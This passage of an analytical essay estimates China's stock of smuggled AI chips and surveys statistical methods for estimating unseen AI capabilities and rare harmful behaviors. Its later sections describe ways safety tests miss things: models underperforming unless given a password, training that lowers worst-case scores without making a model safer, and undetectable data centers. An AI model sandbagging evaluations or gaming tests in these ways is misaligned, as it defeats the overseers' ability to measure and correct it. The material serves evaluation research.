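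The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 10% would imply 2 million in all, 25% would imply 800,000, and 80% would imply only 250,000. Epoch gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note, which would imply about 333,000 chips.

Epoch's total is also unstable because a few cases account for most of it. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, although it hasn't published how many were in the additional warehouses. If Nvidia is right, about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100e would come off Epoch's list. But Grunewald also cites press allegations that a single broker helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than all of Epoch's cases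 together. It is unclear how far those chips overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

### Estimates that share their inputs

Epoch's figure is similar to two from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median comes from a model that extrapolates from known cases. Separately, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers could be advertising the same servers, and without serial numbers nobody can remove the duplicates.

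The other estimate is in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter published in April 2026. It took the CNAS figure for 2024, treated each chip as one H100e, and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from a simulation of its own, for a total of about 452,000. Epoch's comparison of the three gives these medians and 90% intervals:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
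| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure, and Epoch took from CNAS both the number of dealers in 2024 and the usual range of sales per dealer. All three depend heavily on investigations by a few newspapers. The same news also changes the estimates. When prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Epoch's total for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch counts about 30% more chips, and partly because it assumes that about half of them were Blackwells, Nvidia's newer and faster generation.

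Trade statistics are closer to independent evidence. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's price per unit of computing power, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. That is a large amount for one route, and it is compatible with Epoch's total.

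Customs gaps can have innocent causes. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that China records 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan records sending there. They note that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, and that the category includes ordinary servers. They still infer smuggling, partly because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price typical of AI servers. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At one kilowatt per chip, that would be more than 1.5 million chips, far above Epoch's median. However, the estimate dates from late 2026 and comes from a data product that the firm sells.

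### China's total computing power

Smuggled chips are one part of a larger total. ChinaTalk added up four sources:

| Source | Median (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

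The figure for rented chips includes a multiplier for undiscovered access, so it depends on another assumed detection rate. ChinaTalk calls the range for the total a 90% interval, but its ends match the sums of the four estimates' lower and upper ends. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so if their errors are largely independent, the range is probably wider than a 90% interval needs to be.

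In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated China's total chip stock from demand. He put the needs of Chinese AI services at 237,000 H100e running continuously. He assumed that 55% of the chips deployed for these services are busy at any moment, which gave him 431,000 chips, and added 128,000 for training. He guessed that 20% of China's whole stock is in use at a given moment, so he divided the sum, about 558,000, by 20% to get 2.8 million.

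Corvino and his colleague did not compare numbers until both had finished, so neither copied the other. But the match still depends on the 20% figure. The demand estimate would be 5.6 million with 10% and 1.9 million with 30%, so changing the percentage could make it match almost any total in the supply estimate's range.

The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes deployed chips that are idle, and dividing by the share of the stock in use adds them again. Corvino's training budget of 298 million chip-hours a year averages 34,000 chips at any moment. Adding the inference chips brings the number in use to about 271,000, and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure. The demand and supply estimates may also measure different things, since the 20% refers to chips that China has bought, while over a third of the supply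 total consists of chips that Chinese companies rent. The demand estimate is therefore useful mainly as a check on the order of magnitude.

Newer figures mostly agree with the supply count when rented chips are excluded. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs records, that about 10% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's total without rented chips is about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the 20 million that Epoch then estimated for the world. But ChinaTalk took its figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips from Epoch, so these sources overlap too. Grunewald wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's figures imply 52%, but Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate that ChinaTalk used.

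A reader's comment on the supply article cites a more independent figure from a Chinese government speech, which put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations. Even a reliable national total wouldn't show where the chips are, and a data center with up to roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents could probably go undetected even if no one actively tried to hide it.

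## Estimating AI capabilities that have not been observed

A hidden data center matters because of the AI systems its owner can build and run there. One might try to estimate the capabilities of those systems the way wartime analysts estimated tank production. The capability of the best public model would correspond to the highest serial number observed, and the estimate for the best hidden model would be somewhat higher.

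### The best public model as a sample maximum

When Goodman's rule is applied to an index of AI ability, its estimate depends on the index's zero point, which is arbitrary. If five public models score 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160, the rule puts the best model in existence at 160 × 1.2 − 1, or 191. If the index's designers had added 1,000 points to every score, the rule would give 1,391, which is 391 on the old scale, although the models would be the same. Tank numbers don't have this problem because a tank numbered 60 has 59 tanks before it, whereas a score of 160 doesn't imply 159 weaker models. The version of the rule that uses the spread of the numbers doesn't depend on the zero point, but it still assumes that exactly one model has each whole-number score in the range.

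Public models aren't a random sample either, because companies decide which models to release and when. Companies also train and test each model before releasing it, so the newest models are nearly always missing from the sample, and any estimate of capabilities based on it would probably be too low.

The formula also requires a highest serial number, but AI ability has no known maximum. A test marked out of 100 has a maximum score, but two models that reach it may differ greatly in what else they can do. The best public result is therefore only a lower bound on the best ability that exists.

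An example from September 2026 shows how far the bound can lag. OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down because a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the question for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra." No calculation from the scores of public models could have revealed that gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company had released Astra only the week before. OpenAI had been training the internal model since August 28, set it to work on September 1, and switched to a further-trained version before the proof arrived on September 5.

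Outsiders learned of the model only because OpenAI chose to announce it, and a company can also choose which results to announce. Earlier that summer, OpenAI had used an unreleased version of Astra to solve ten mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The ten proofs show that the model could solve such problems, but not how often it succeeded.

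### Counting the kinds seen once or twice

Analysts can estimate a model's capabilities better when they can query it repeatedly, because they draw the sample of answers themselves. Statistical methods can then estimate what the sample leaves out, but none of them helps when analysts can't query the model at all.

One of these methods also comes from the war. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center. If n observations include f1 kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about f1/n. This is because, if we set aside each observation in turn, its kind is missing from the rest of the sample only if it appeared once, which is true of f1 of the n observations.

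Chao1, an estimator named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the same kind of evidence to estimate how many kinds exist. If S is the number of kinds seen and f2 the number seen exactly twice, there are probably at least

S + f1² / (2 × f2)

kinds in all. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers of 120 kinds, with 30 kinds appearing once and 10 twice. The Good–Turing estimate is 30/1,000, or a 3% chance that the next answer is new. Chao1 gives 120 + 900/20, or 165 kinds, so at least 45 remain unseen.

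To derive the formula, suppose each kind appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, with a different λ for each kind, and that the counts follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events. The expected numbers of kinds seen never, once and twice are the sums of e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2 over all kinds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most the first sum times twice the third. The expected number of unseen kinds is therefore at least f1²/(2 × f2), where f1 and f2 are the expected numbers of kinds seen once and twice.

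The true number of kinds may be much larger. If there were 10,000 more kinds, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of appearing in any given answer, together they would appear in about one of the thousand answers. The data would look almost the same, but the total would exceed 10,000.

The 3% figure is more reliable, provided the draws are independent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a worst-case guarantee that, with 1,000 observations, the Good–Turing estimate is within 16 percentage points of the true chance at 95% confidence. A standard large-sample approximation gives a narrower range for this example, about 1.6% to 4.4%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety testing, to estimate how often a system in use will meet situations that its tests covered too thinly or not at all.

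Both formulas depend on what the analyst counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies them to language models, using a program that groups items by the words they share. With the strictest grouping, nearly every item formed its own kind, so the chance that the next item would be a new kind stayed close to 100%, and the number of kinds appeared to have no limit.

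### How many theorems a model can name

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a formula related to these to estimate how many mathematical theorems language models know. They note that asking a model directly doesn't work because the answers are often inconsistent or exaggerated. Instead, they prompted each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 theorems. They kept a name only if it contained the word "theorem" and they could find it on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, and merged names that led to the same page.

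They then estimated how many new theorems would appear in t times as many further answers. The classical formula for this is

t × f1 − t² × f2 + t³ × f3 − …

where f3 counts the kinds seen three times, and so on. It is unstable when t is large. For the sample of 1,000 answers above, the first two terms at t = 100 are 3,000 and −100,000. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms, and set t to 100. Five of their results were:

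| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but the estimate ranks GPT-4o higher because a larger share of the names it produced were rare. Li and colleagues find this plausible, since GPT-4o was trained on more text.

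The reversal depends on extrapolating from 600,000 answers to another 60 million. The method accurately predicted a hidden part of the data from the rest, but this was tested only up to t = 3. The answers also aren't independent draws, since a model listing 20 theorems will usually avoid repeating itself.

A more basic problem is that the study counts a theorem as known if a model can produce its name, which the paper acknowledges is not the same as understanding it. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows less than a sixth as much mathematics as a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which is hard to believe. Claude probably kept naming the same famous theorems. The estimates also rose when the researchers gave clearer instructions or made the sampling more random, so they partly measure how varied a model's answers are under a particular prompt.

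### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

For safety, the worst thing a model does often matters more than the number of things it can do. A developer may test a few thousand prompts and see no dangerous answers, but users may then send the model billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst of a large number of prompts from a small test.

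They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. This can be above zero even if the model refuses every time in the test. They converted each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that near the top the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is often close to a straight line, aψ + b. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

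ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log₁₀ p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third twice more, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have a probability of about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

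This method resembles the tank estimate, which also uses the spacing of the observed numbers to infer what lies beyond the highest one. But it doesn't require the scale to have a maximum, because the analyst chooses n.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but ignores other ways of giving the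 same instructions.

They also wrote system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On these questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

### Unrepresentative tests and underperforming models

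Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their "deployment" prompts from the same source, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, predicting the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models.

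They explain that a test may lack an entire kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. The highest test scores then all come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them cannot predict the scores of the missing kind. In another experiment, they tested a model guarding a password with only the mildest attempts to extract it, and the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They propose training the model so that its worst scores fall on the line, which cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment. But they acknowledge that a model trained this way might lower its scores without becoming safer, so developers would have to check it with other measures.

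A small test can also mislead if it asks each question only once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but in 10,000 tries it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. They reduced the number of samples needed by creating an unsafe version of the model and correcting for the change, which requires access to the model's internals.

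Outsiders usually lack that access. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed only prompts and replies, so they could test closed models such as GPT-5.4. However, their probabilities apply to prompts they generated artificially, and they warn against using these probabilities to estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use.

Better sampling won't help if a model performs below its ability in the test. Suppose a model answers questions about a certain subject only when given a password. Without the password, those answers never appear, so they add nothing to f1, and the highest elicitation probabilities provide no evidence of them. A model can underperform without being deceptive, as Claude's short list of theorems suggests. Researchers can train a model further to draw out hidden behavior, but Jones and colleagues point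 out that such searches can miss a behavior or find one too rare to matter.

### From chips to capabilities

If outsiders can't question a model, they might try to infer its ability from its developer's chips. A simple formula for the computation in a training run is

chips × share used × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × time.

A chip count is only the first term in an estimate of capabilities. Two developers could each have chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s and still use very different amounts of computation for training. If one devotes half of its chips to a 90-day training run and achieves 40% of their peak speed, it performs about 3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations. If the other devotes 5% of its chips to a run of the same length and achieves 20% of peak speed, it performs a twentieth as many. But if the second developer's training methods need only a fifth of the computation for the same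 result, the effective gap shrinks from a factor of 20 to a factor of four.

The fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data, because a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data. It also depends on how well the software keeps thousands of chips busy at once. The H100-equivalent leaves out both memory bandwidth and software.

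An AI's capabilities also depend on the computing power used after training. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) in 88 hours, or about 410,000 a second. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of chips. The work would have required about 4,100 chips if each produced 100 tokens a second, or 410 if each produced 1,000, not counting the computation needed to read the agents' messages. Either number would fit in a data center small enough to go undetected, although training the model would have required far more chips.

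The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. A few days earlier, nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. They used less than a hundredth of the agent-hours that 10,000 agents could work in 88 hours. A developer with the same model and a small fraction of the chips could therefore still have produced a major mathematical result.
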